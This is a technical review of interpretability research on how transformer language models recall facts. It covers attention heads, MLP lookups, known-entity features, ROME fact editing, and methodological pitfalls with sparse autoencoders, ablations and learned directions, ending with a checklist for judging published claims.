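No part ranks "Italy" first, but the sum does, by 1.3 over "Spain". That makes "Italy" about 3.7 times as probable.

Any prediction of a transformer is a sum of contributions because the residual stream is a sum. The substantive claim is that these contributions depend on different words, and two findings support it. For "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head promotes "basketball" even though the prompt asks for a country. Also, patching the most important relation heads did not reduce performance on average, so these heads don't seem to need information about the subject.

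Mixed heads fit this pattern less well, because information about the subject has already reached the relation's tokens, so what these heads read there often favours the correct answer. Preliminary results from Chughtai and colleagues also suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

A model can't recall some facts by addition alone, for the same reason that it can't handle "not" that way. Suppose Anna was born in Paris and died in London, and Ben was born in London and died in Paris. Changing "died in" to "was born in" has to shift the model towards "Paris" for Anna and towards "London" for Ben, so the phrase can't make the same contribution for both.

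For people like Anna and Ben, the relation has to affect what the model retrieves about the person, as Geva and colleagues describe. Subject heads could do this through their attention weights, which Chughtai and colleagues say sometimes depend on the relation. Addition is enough when only one thing connected with the subject fits the relation, as when the subject is the Colosseum and the relation asks for a country. Prompts about births and deaths would show whether models use a different mechanism when addition isn't enough.

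### Disagreement about where the lookup happens

In both accounts, the model retrieves facts about the subject at the subject's own position. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) found that GPT-2 Small instead moves a country's name to the last token before retrieving its capital. Two attention heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero, out of 12) copy the name. For "The capital of France is", the logit lens at the last token first gives "France" a higher probability than "Paris". The MLP in layer 10 then makes "Paris" more probable, working like a function that takes a country and returns its capital. The paper reports similar mechanisms in models up to Llama-2-7B.

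The researchers would have missed this MLP if they had applied the logit lens only to its output. That output is almost perpendicular to the output vectors of both the country and the capital, but adding it to the residual stream changes which of them is more probable. To explain this, the researchers used linear regression to split the output into multiples of earlier activations and a constant vector. They then projected the constant vector onto the plane that contains the two output vectors. The projection had a cosine similarity of 0.946 with the direction from the country to the capital (1 would be a perfect match). However, a plane has only two dimensions, so for any one country a random vector would match as well about one time in ten.

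Recall could happen at both locations. One of the two heads can also turn a country into its capital by itself, as in the account by Geva and colleagues. A late lookup may suit country names, which are common words with a regular set of capitals, better than the varied subjects in the other studies.

The roles of MLPs and attention may also differ between model families. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 correctly recalled facts for each. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, early MLPs at the subject's last token had large effects, as before. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention had the larger effect, mostly in one layer.

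A second test contradicted this. When the researchers restored a state but kept the early attention layers at their noisy values, the Qwen models lost very little of the recovered probability. Choe and colleagues concluded that this test fails to suppress attention properly, so they ran a third. They set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and measured how many of the model's top 50 words relate to the subject. By that measure, attention again mattered more than MLPs in the Qwen models.

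They infer that these models store facts in early attention, but early attention may instead assemble the subject's name. To recognise "Space Needle", a model first has to combine " Space" and " Needle", and only attention can do that. Restoring early attention would then restore the name, and MLPs could look up the fact afterwards. Removing early attention would also make the top words less relevant, because the model could no longer identify the subject. The result therefore shows that early attention matters in these models, but not what it contributes. Comparing one-token subjects with longer ones would help separate the two explanations, since a one-token name needs no assembly.

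Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, proposes a way to recognise a lookup from the weights themselves. If one input feature, such as "Michael Jordan", triggers the output "plays basketball", the model is recalling. If many inputs jointly produce an output, it is combining them, as when an image model detects a circle from several edges. For an output feature k, his proposed measure is

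largest weight into k / sum of all weights into k,

using absolute values. A value near 1 would indicate recall and a value near 0 combination. Beckmann has not tested the measure, and it has trouble with his own example. If a model associates 1,000 players with basketball equally strongly, the value for "plays basketball" is at most 0.001, which would count as combination. Multiplying each weight by its input's activation on a given prompt would avoid this, because only one of the players would then be active.

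### When the prompt contradicts a remembered fact

A model that has learned that Warsaw is the capital of Poland may be given a prompt in which the capital is London. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) built 62,992 such prompts by pairing countries with wrong capitals. Each prompt contains the false statement followed by a question about the country's capital. Pythia-1.4B gave the capital it had learned in 43% of cases and the one from the prompt in 26%.

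The model gave the remembered answer more often for countries that appear frequently in the training text. It was less likely to give the false capital if that capital was a common word. Larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave the remembered answer more often.

Yu and colleagues then looked for attention heads that promote one of the two answers. In Pythia-1.4B, head 7 in layer 15 promoted the remembered capital. When they multiplied its value vectors by −0.7, the model gave the capital from the prompt in 86.2% of cases and the remembered one in only 4%. Strengthening the head had a much smaller effect, raising remembered answers from 43% to 50%.

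A negative factor makes the head suppress the capital it would normally promote, instead of only removing the head's effect. The jump from 26% to 86.2% therefore overstates how much the model depends on the head. Setting the head's output to zero would better test whether the head is necessary.

With the same settings on CounterFact, a collection of facts from many domains, the model gave fewer answers of both kinds and more invalid ones, so the head also isn't a general switch between memory and prompt. Its weights mainly promote geographical words, which makes it look more like one of the subject heads that Chughtai and colleagues describe, specialising in places.

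### Suppression in the last layer

Lv and colleagues found that the models they studied lower the probability of the correct answer in the final layer. Most attention heads in that layer attend to the first token of the prompt and add frequent words such as "and" and "a" to the prediction. The last MLP pushes the residual stream towards an average of all output vectors, weighted by how common each token is. When they blocked attention to the first token and subtracted the MLP's constant contribution, the probability of the correct capital in GPT-2 Small rose from 5.53% to 25.93%.

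They call this an anti-overconfidence mechanism, because training heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. The lower probability may also be appropriate, since many sentences that begin "The capital of France is" continue with "a" or "the". The suppression is also weaker when the prompt contains examples showing that a city should follow.

Studies of recall that measure only probabilities can mislead, because removing a component that promotes "the" makes "Paris" more probable but hardly changes the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome".

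### Features for known and unknown names

The features most directly about factual knowledge indicate whether the model has facts to recall, rather than representing any particular fact. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found them with existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the models about nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and left out the rest.

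For each SAE feature, they measured the share of known names and the share of unknown names on whose last token it is active. The difference is the feature's separation score. A feature for famous athletes could score well on players alone, so they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of name. They also dropped features that are active on more than 2% of random tokens. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature is active on the known names "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the unknown names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

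Titles of songs released after the models were trained provided an independent test of the features. The unknown-name feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma-2-2B, 55% in Gemma-2-9B and 76% in Llama-3.1-8B. The known-name features were active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. Some titles may resemble older ones, but the unknown-name features miss many names that couldn't have been in the training data.

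The researchers then steered the chat versions of the models, which sometimes decline to answer when they lack information. On 100 questions about unknown names, turning on the unknown-name feature made Gemma-2-2B refuse almost every time. Turning on the known-name feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model invented an answer about a player who doesn't exist. To test whether refusals depended on the unknown-name direction, the researchers changed the weights so that no component could write along it, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in Gemma-2-9B, and in Llama-3.1-8B turning on the known-name feature did not reduce refusals.

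The steering was strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual stream. A published series of answers about the player Leo Barnhorst gives some reassurance that weaker steering also works. Gemma-2-2B at first answers that he was born in Berlin, but it already refuses to answer at less than half the usual strength. At more than twice the usual strength, its answers become garbled. The weight change is better evidence about normal behaviour because it adds nothing to the activations.

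These features also affect the heads that extract facts. In Gemma-2-2B, such heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Turning on the unknown-name feature reduced attention to the name, even for known names. Ferrando and colleagues compared this effect with those of ten random features. It was significantly stronger in nine comparisons for Gemma-2-2B and in all ten for Llama-3.1-8B, but in only one for Gemma-2-9B. A feature for unknown names may therefore both prompt a refusal and make it harder for later layers to retrieve an answer.

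The features might simply respond to how predictable a name is. "Submarine" is easy to predict after "Yellow" but surprising after "Turquoise". The researchers reject this explanation because the features' activity barely correlates with the token's probability (at most 0.067). But the known-name feature in Gemma-2-2B is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and such a rare feature can't correlate strongly with anything measured over all tokens. If it simply switched on and off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens it marks are almost 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest, which is a large difference. This objection to the researchers' argument is weaker for the unknown-name feature, whose correlation is practically zero. Comparing known and unknown names whose last tokens are equally predictable would settle whether predictability explains the features' activity.

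A model can recognize a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a feature that separates correct from incorrect answers among the questions that the chat models did answer. Given one wrong and one correct answer, the best feature in Gemma-2B, an earlier model, ranks them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This feature is also active on phrases like "remains under investigation" in news reports.

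### Two-step recall and refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied similar behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. They trained sparse features to stand in for the model's MLPs. They then drew an attribution graph for each prompt, showing how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer.

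One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas. These combine with features that promote naming a capital, and the model answers "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore uses the intermediate step, although the graph also contains a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin".

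Part of this resembles additive recall, since Austin is both a capital and connected with Texas. The difference from the Colosseum example is that "Texas" isn't in the prompt, so the model has to recall it before it can recall the capital.

The researchers also compared questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented name, Michael Batkin. In this model, features for declining to answer are on by default. Features for known names and answers suppress them, and features for unknown names strengthen them. When the researchers forced the known-answer features on for Michael Batkin, the model claimed that he plays chess. As in Gemma-2-2B, recognising a name and inventing an answer are closely linked. The default also explains some errors, because a familiar name can switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the fact asked for.

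Attribution graphs keep the attention weights fixed from the original run, so they show what information the heads move but not why a head attends to one word instead of another. Geva and Chughtai differ on that second point. The researchers also say the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Facts that become harder to recall after fine-tuning

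A model can answer a question wrongly even when the fact is stored in its weights. In *MoRFI*, Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (2026) fine-tuned three models on questions and answers, varying the share of facts unknown to the original model from 0% to 100%. Models trained on a larger share of unknown facts did worse on other questions.

The researchers then looked for SAE features in the middle layer whose average activity rises or falls steadily with the share of unknown facts. They used each candidate feature to steer the models trained only on unknown facts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

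| Model | Trained on known facts | Trained on unknown facts | The same, with the best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.3 | 17.8 | 23.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36.0 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.9 | 15.7 | 21.9 |

Steering with one feature recovers about two fifths of the lost accuracy in Llama and Mistral, and about a fifth in Gemma. Steering with features whose activity hadn't changed with the training data mostly lowered accuracy. For the best features, the model trained on known facts also gets 72% to 87% of the recovered answers right. Steering adds the same direction for every question, so it can't supply the individual answers, and at least some of the facts must have survived the training.

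It is less clear what the features do. The gains are largest for questions about countries and capitals, and two of the best Llama features are active on geographical terms, so steering with them might mainly make place names more probable. In the additive account, this would strengthen the relation's contribution, and what remains of the subject's contribution would then pick out the right place. Steering would then do more to make the model answer with a place name than to restore its access to the fact. Measuring the logit difference between the correct country and other countries would help distinguish better access to the fact from a general increase in the probability of place names.

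Dimakopoulos and colleagues do not claim to have found the mechanism of forgetting. The best steering strengths push the features well past their values in the model trained on known facts, so the intervention doesn't simply undo what the training did.

### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues tested their account of storage by changing facts. Their method, ROME, edits the second matrix W of one MLP in the middle layers. They treat this matrix as a memory. The neuron activations k at the subject's last token are the key, and the output Wk is the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they first search for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris". They then change W so that the Space Needle's key k* produces v*:

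W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The matrix C describes how keys vary in a sample of Wikipedia text. Among all changes that produce v*, this one disturbs the values of the sampled keys least. For another subject with key k, the MLP's output changes by

(v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

For the Space Needle itself, the fraction is 1. If C is the identity matrix, both keys have length one, and another tower's key has a dot product of 0.6 with k*, that tower gets 60% of the change. An edit can therefore also affect subjects with similar keys.

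ROME is good at changing the fact it targets, and Meng and colleagues took this as support for their account. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether edits work better in the layers where causal tracing locates the fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and tried ROME at several layers for each. Their main score divides the increase in the new answer's probability by the largest possible increase. If the new answer is "Paris" and its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the score is 0.7/0.8, or about 0.88.

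At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be in layers 16 to 20, but editing them at layer 6 still worked.

However, there was little variation for tracing to explain. The average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so most of the effect of the choice of layer must come from the last layer doing worse. Other measures of success leave more room for differences, and they report that the result also holds with other measures, editing methods, models and datasets. They also tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact. Tracing predicted success only when the edit closely imitated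 causal tracing, with a noisy subject and the true answer as its target. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

The result is less strange if an edit is seen as a kind of permanent steering. ROME searches for a layer output that makes the model answer "Paris", so it can succeed at any layer whose output affects the answer strongly enough. The edit can override the old fact without removing it. A successful edit is therefore evidence that the edited layer can control the answer, but not that the fact was stored there.

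*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact from those that extract it and put it into the form of an answer. According to the paper, methods that choose components by their effect on the output tend to pick the second kind. After those are edited, a question in another format can still reach the fact by a different route, and a little retraining can restore the original route. Editing the lookup components made the changes more robust. On this view, what Hase and colleagues found is a problem with using causal tracing as a guide, not with every way of locating a fact.

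A useful edit also has to leave other facts unchanged. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that methods guided by causal tracing often change similar but unrelated facts. Under ROME's formula, for example, this can happen because subjects with similar keys share part of the change. The paper proposes editing selected neurons instead of whole layers, which makes the edited model's text somewhat less fluent.

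## How these tests can mislead

ROME can change a fact by editing a layer where causal tracing finds no sign of that fact, so an intervention can succeed without showing how the model normally works. A feature may reflect the text or the dictionary instead of the model, and ablating a feature may have no effect even though the model uses it.

### Features in untrained models

A clear description of a feature doesn't show that the model has learned it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, which can't make a verb agree with its subject. To score a feature, they had a language model describe it from the texts that activate it most, then use the description to judge whether marked tokens activate it. The scores were often close to those for trained models,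 especially in the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters. They fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

The control suggests that the features come from the token vectors. In a random model, " dogs" still starts from the same vector each time, and the layers apparently preserve enough of that vector for an SAE to find it. An SAE can therefore find a feature for " dogs" in an untrained model, but not one for plural nouns in general, because the random vectors for " dogs" and " lamps" have nothing in common. Heap and colleagues also randomized the layers while keeping the trained token vectors. A plural feature could survive there, since those vectors already mark number.

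A researcher can run the whole search on both kinds of random model and count how many features pass. Measuring how many different tokens activate a feature also helps, because features become less tied to single tokens from layer to layer in trained models but not in random ones. Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but they object to average scores that can't identify which ones. Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores separate a trained one-layer model from a random one, which fits the larger gap in small models.

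### Random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE instead, mainly for Gemma-2-2B. One baseline fixes the feature directions at random values and trains only the weights that compute each feature's activation. A "soft-frozen" baseline lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

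In an SAE with random directions, the best single feature detected concepts such as sentiment as accurately as the best one in a fully trained SAE (0.70 for both at one setting). On RAVEL's test of factual edits, the trained SAE scored 0.72 to 0.74, the soft-frozen SAE up to 0.78, and the SAE with random directions 0.57 to 0.62. The trained SAE explained 85% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen SAE and 58% for the one with random directions.

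The claim that random baselines match trained SAEs depends heavily on the soft-frozen version, in which training can still turn features away from their random starting directions. A feature with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can align a feature with something real much more closely than chance would.

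The result with fully random directions is still a problem for anyone searching for grammatical features. Choosing the feature that best separates plural from singular sentences is a detection test, and among 73,728 features some will do well by chance. Running the same search on an SAE with random directions shows how well the best feature can do by chance.

A dictionary can also miss real features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, mostly the frequent ones. Failing to find a rare grammatical property is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

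### Features that change with the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if their directions and their detecting weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For an SAE with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. In Pythia-160M, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of eight others. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, so a clear label doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in an SAE trained from different starting weights.

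Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that high consistency is possible, reporting 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active features. But this number is an average similarity, not a share of features. If half of the features matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80 although only half would count as shared. Paulo and Belrose also found TopK SAEs less stable than older ones trained with a penalty, while Song and colleagues found TopK better on a small artificial problem where the dictionary had exactly the right size. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that stability also depends on k, with about 64% of features stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256.

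Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Across 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features respond more often to punctuation and word fragments, while descriptions of stable ones more often mention phrases and syntactic roles. The unstable features also occupy a similar region of activation space in every run, so different runs may be dividing the same information in different ways.

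One check is to look for the feature in a second SAE training run. Finding it in several layers of a public collection may not be an independent test, because the SAEs may share a seed. According to Paulo and Belrose, all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, the collection for Gemma-2, do. The evidence is better when separate studies find similar mechanisms with different SAEs, as happened for verb agreement in Pythia-70M.

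### The model's own neurons as a baseline

An MLP's output is already a sum of vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compares this decomposition with an SAE's to see how much the SAE improves on it. The table gives the results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and of Llama-3.1-8B. "Description" is how well a written description predicts when a unit is active, and "detection" is how well a few units identify a concept.

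| Units | Description, Gemma | Description, Llama | Detection, Gemma | Detection, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| MLP neurons | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Only the ten most active neurons | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Keeping only the ten most active neurons on each token almost removes the gap in description scores between neurons and SAE features. The detection scores are weak evidence for any of these methods, because neurons with random weights score close to the best result. One annotator judged 50 SAE features and 50 neurons, and found a higher-level concept in 9 of the features and 8 of the neurons. Most units of both kinds showed no clear pattern.

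SAEs did better at separating gender from profession, but the score used is one of those Chanin considers unreliable. A better defence of SAEs is that the comparison covers only MLP outputs. The residual stream has no neurons, so studying it at " senators" still requires an SAE or some other way of choosing directions. For claims about MLPs, a paper should show that its SAE features explain more than the neurons do, especially since about 200 neurons account for most of Llama-3.1-8B's verb agreement.

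### Ablations that depend on the dictionary

A successful ablation may not carry over to another SAE for the same model. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, analysed 3.9 million features from six models. For their ablations they chose features tied to a single word, since removing such a feature should lower that word's logit. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, this lowered the logit significantly more than removing comparable random features did.

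The effects were often small. For nouns, the logit dropped by 0.06 on average, and only 13% of the features changed it by more than 0.1. The test also measures a word's logit at positions where the word's feature is already active. Since a text rarely repeats a word immediately, a drop there may hardly affect what the model writes.

Cho and colleagues then ranked the vocabulary with the logit lens before and after removing each feature. With LlamaScope SAEs, the word's rank stayed within twice its old value for 96% to 98% of features, compared with 62% to 71% for Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2. They conclude that LlamaScope features are redundant, because others compensate for a missing one. But removing a feature that contributed little in the first place would give the same result. The full comparison also uses LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and a DeepSeek model, so the difference could come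 from the language models instead of the SAEs.

Gemma-3-1B allows a cleaner comparison because two SAE families were available for it. With Gemma Scope, removing features had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers, and 91% of features left the word's rank nearly unchanged. With the other family, the effect was significant in 18 of 25 layers, and 68% of features left the rank nearly unchanged. The choice of SAE can therefore change the result for a single model. Cho and colleagues defend the finding that such features are necessary, but advise repeating the ablation whenever the SAE changes.

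### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE often replaces one general feature with several narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. A small SAE might have one feature for plural nouns, while a larger one might have separate features for plural people and plural objects. The noun features in Pythia-70M that favour people or objects may be an example. Removing one narrow feature affects only some nouns, which makes the model's use of grammatical number look more limited than it is.

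In absorption, a general feature stays inactive on some words because a more specific feature covers them. Paulo and Belrose mention an example from earlier work, in which a feature for words starting with L can be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

The same could happen with grammar. In an invented example, a model represents " dogs" as d + p and " children" as c + p, where p is the plural direction. The SAE has separate features for d and p, so two are active on " dogs". Because " children" is a common word, training may produce a single feature for c + p, which reduces the number of active features from two to one. The plural feature is then active on most plural nouns but not on " children". When a researcher removes the plural feature, the model no longer prefers "are" after "The dogs" but still does after "The children". The result looks like evidence of a separate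 mechanism for irregular plurals, although the model represents both nouns in the same way.

To detect this, the researcher can list the plural nouns on which the feature is inactive and examine which features are active instead. If c and p are perpendicular and equally long, the " children" feature has a cosine of 0.71 with the plural direction, far too high to be chance. The researcher can also remove the direction p from the whole activation, which removes plurality from " children" too, regardless of which features the dictionary contains.

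Ye and colleagues measured absorption with a score that is higher when a simple concept is spread over more features. SAEs scored about 0.09 and neurons almost zero. The concepts were spelling patterns such as "starts with S", so the scores don't measure how often absorption affects grammar.

### Activations outside the normal range

Suppose a plural feature never exceeds 6 in ordinary text, and a later neuron promotes plural verbs only when the feature exceeds 10. Clamping the feature at 20 will make the model write "are", but through a neuron that plays no part in ordinary agreement. Forcing a feature can mislead even without such a threshold. For example, Pythia's feature 4:mlp:961 followed the wrong noun in ordinary sentences.

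Researchers should record the range of values the feature takes on ordinary text and report the effect of changing it at several strengths, including some within that range. An effect outside the range may be enough for someone who only wants to change the model's output. An unusual activation is also not necessarily a problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites a distinction by Grant and colleagues between harmless departures from normal activity and those that activate hidden pathways.

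Swapping in values from real sentences can still put the model in a state that never occurs in an ordinary run, because values that are each normal may never occur together.

### Directions that activate a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network. Given a number x, it computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second value plus the third, so the network outputs x. The first value has no effect on the output. The second is dormant: it could affect the output but is always zero.

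For the input 1 the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and for the input 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Replacing the first run's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the second run's changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1). The output is twice the second value plus the third, so it becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap seems to have transferred the input, but the third value, which normally carries it, is still 1. The output changed because the direction combines the first two values, so the difference between the runs in the first value also changed the second, which was 0 in both runs.

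They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on the prompts about Mary and John. They used DAS to learn a direction in the MLP of layer 8 that represents the order of the names, although earlier work had found no significant role for this MLP. Swapping along the direction reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, whereas swapping the entire MLP activation increased it by 8%.

This MLP has 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on later layers. When the researchers removed the part of the learned direction that lay in those dimensions, the direction's effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. In the same test, the effect of a direction learned in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues suggest that dormant pathways also explain why ROME can edit facts in layers where they aren't stored.

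In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the removal test also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, the genuine direction is the third value alone, (0, 0, 1). The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that swapping along this part moves the output only from 1 to 1.8.

However, that calculation doesn't rescale the remaining part to length one, as a swap along a direction requires. With rescaling, the output reaches 5 and the genuine direction passes. The illusory direction passes too, because in a network with a single output, only one direction affects that output. The tiny network therefore can't show whether the removal test works.

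Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP swaps changed the preferred name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share a task, so a component that moves the logit difference by half still matters. Wu and colleagues also see a newly activated pathway as a fact about the network worth discovering, not an illusion. That view is reasonable if the question is what the network could do. The strongest evidence about what it normally does is that swapping the whole MLP activation, which transfers everything that differed there between the two runs, did not produce the effect.

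### A part with more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz turned this comparison into a general check. Intervening on a learned direction often changes the answer more than swapping the whole activation at the same place. In the published CausalGym results, directions learned with DAS typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation.

A swap along one direction can have a larger effect than swapping the whole activation. For small changes, the whole swap has the effect w·Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two activations and w is the gradient of the answer. A swap along a unit vector d has the effect (w·d)(d·Δ). If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the whole swap has an effect of 1, and so does a swap along Δ. A swap along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, because it leaves out the perpendicular direction, which contributes −0.21. Training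 that rewards a larger effect will favour such a direction, whether or not it represents number better.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found this on almost all of 90 tasks in 14 models when they intervened just before the output. Inside six smaller models, they identified 4,630 combinations of layer and sentence region where swapping the whole activation had no clear effect. DAS still produced a clear effect in 4,300 of them. Most of the excess effect disappeared when they trained DAS to match the effect of the whole swap instead of maximising the new answer's probability.

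CausalGym's released code has an error that exchanges the token positions of the two sentences, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After correction, probes and differences in means do almost as well as the whole swap on those tasks, so the published scores understate both methods. DAS still scores highest. A new analysis of Pythia-1B also supports the route from "No" to the later words in sentences like "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". But DAS continues to find effects at "No" in layers where the whole swap has almost none.

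A study that uses a learned direction should therefore also report the effect of swapping the whole activation. If the whole swap has no effect, the learned direction isn't good evidence that the model uses that place. Nor does this prove that the model doesn't use it, because an activation might contain two effects that cancel. A direction that has a larger effect than the whole swap isn't necessarily wrong either. The residual-stream direction that passed the test by Makelov and colleagues has an effect of 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole residual stream. Tanyel and Ayvaz state that their check measures the size of an effect, not whether the direction represents the right property.

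### Effects that stay hidden

An ablation can have little effect because another feature carries the same information or because the model has backup components. Makelov and colleagues note that earlier work found such components, which are normally inactive but take over when researchers remove another one. Researchers can look for this redundancy by removing related features together and comparing the effect with that of removing random groups of the same size.

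Information can also remain in the SAE's error term. The SAEs that Ye and colleagues tested explained 70% of the variance of the MLP output in Gemma-2-2B and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. The unexplained variance doesn't measure how much grammatical information is missing, because a direction with little variance can still determine the verb. In the negation study, the error term accounted for the whole effect in some examples.

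Researchers can measure the effect by swapping the features without the error term. Suppose that swapping the whole activation from a singular sentence into a plural one lowers the logit difference from 3 to −3. If swapping all the features but keeping the original error term lowers it only to 1, the features account for 2 of the 6 points. The rest depends on the error term, alone or in combination with the features. A study that tested only the features would underestimate how much the model relies on this activation.

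### A checklist for published claims

A missing answer to one of these questions doesn't refute a claim, but it limits what the evidence can support.

1. Do the test sentences contain words that the researchers didn't use to find the feature?
2. How well does the same search do on a model with random weights, or with an SAE whose directions are random?
3. Does the feature return with a different seed or SAE family, and does it explain more than the model's own neurons?
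4. On which examples of the property is the feature inactive, and what is active there instead?
5. Did the researchers measure the model's own output? Some features change a probe's answer but not the text.
6. Does the effect appear within the feature's normal range, and is it larger than for random features of similar size?
7. If training produced the direction, how large is the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place?
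8. If an ablation had no effect, did the researchers also remove related features together and test the error term?
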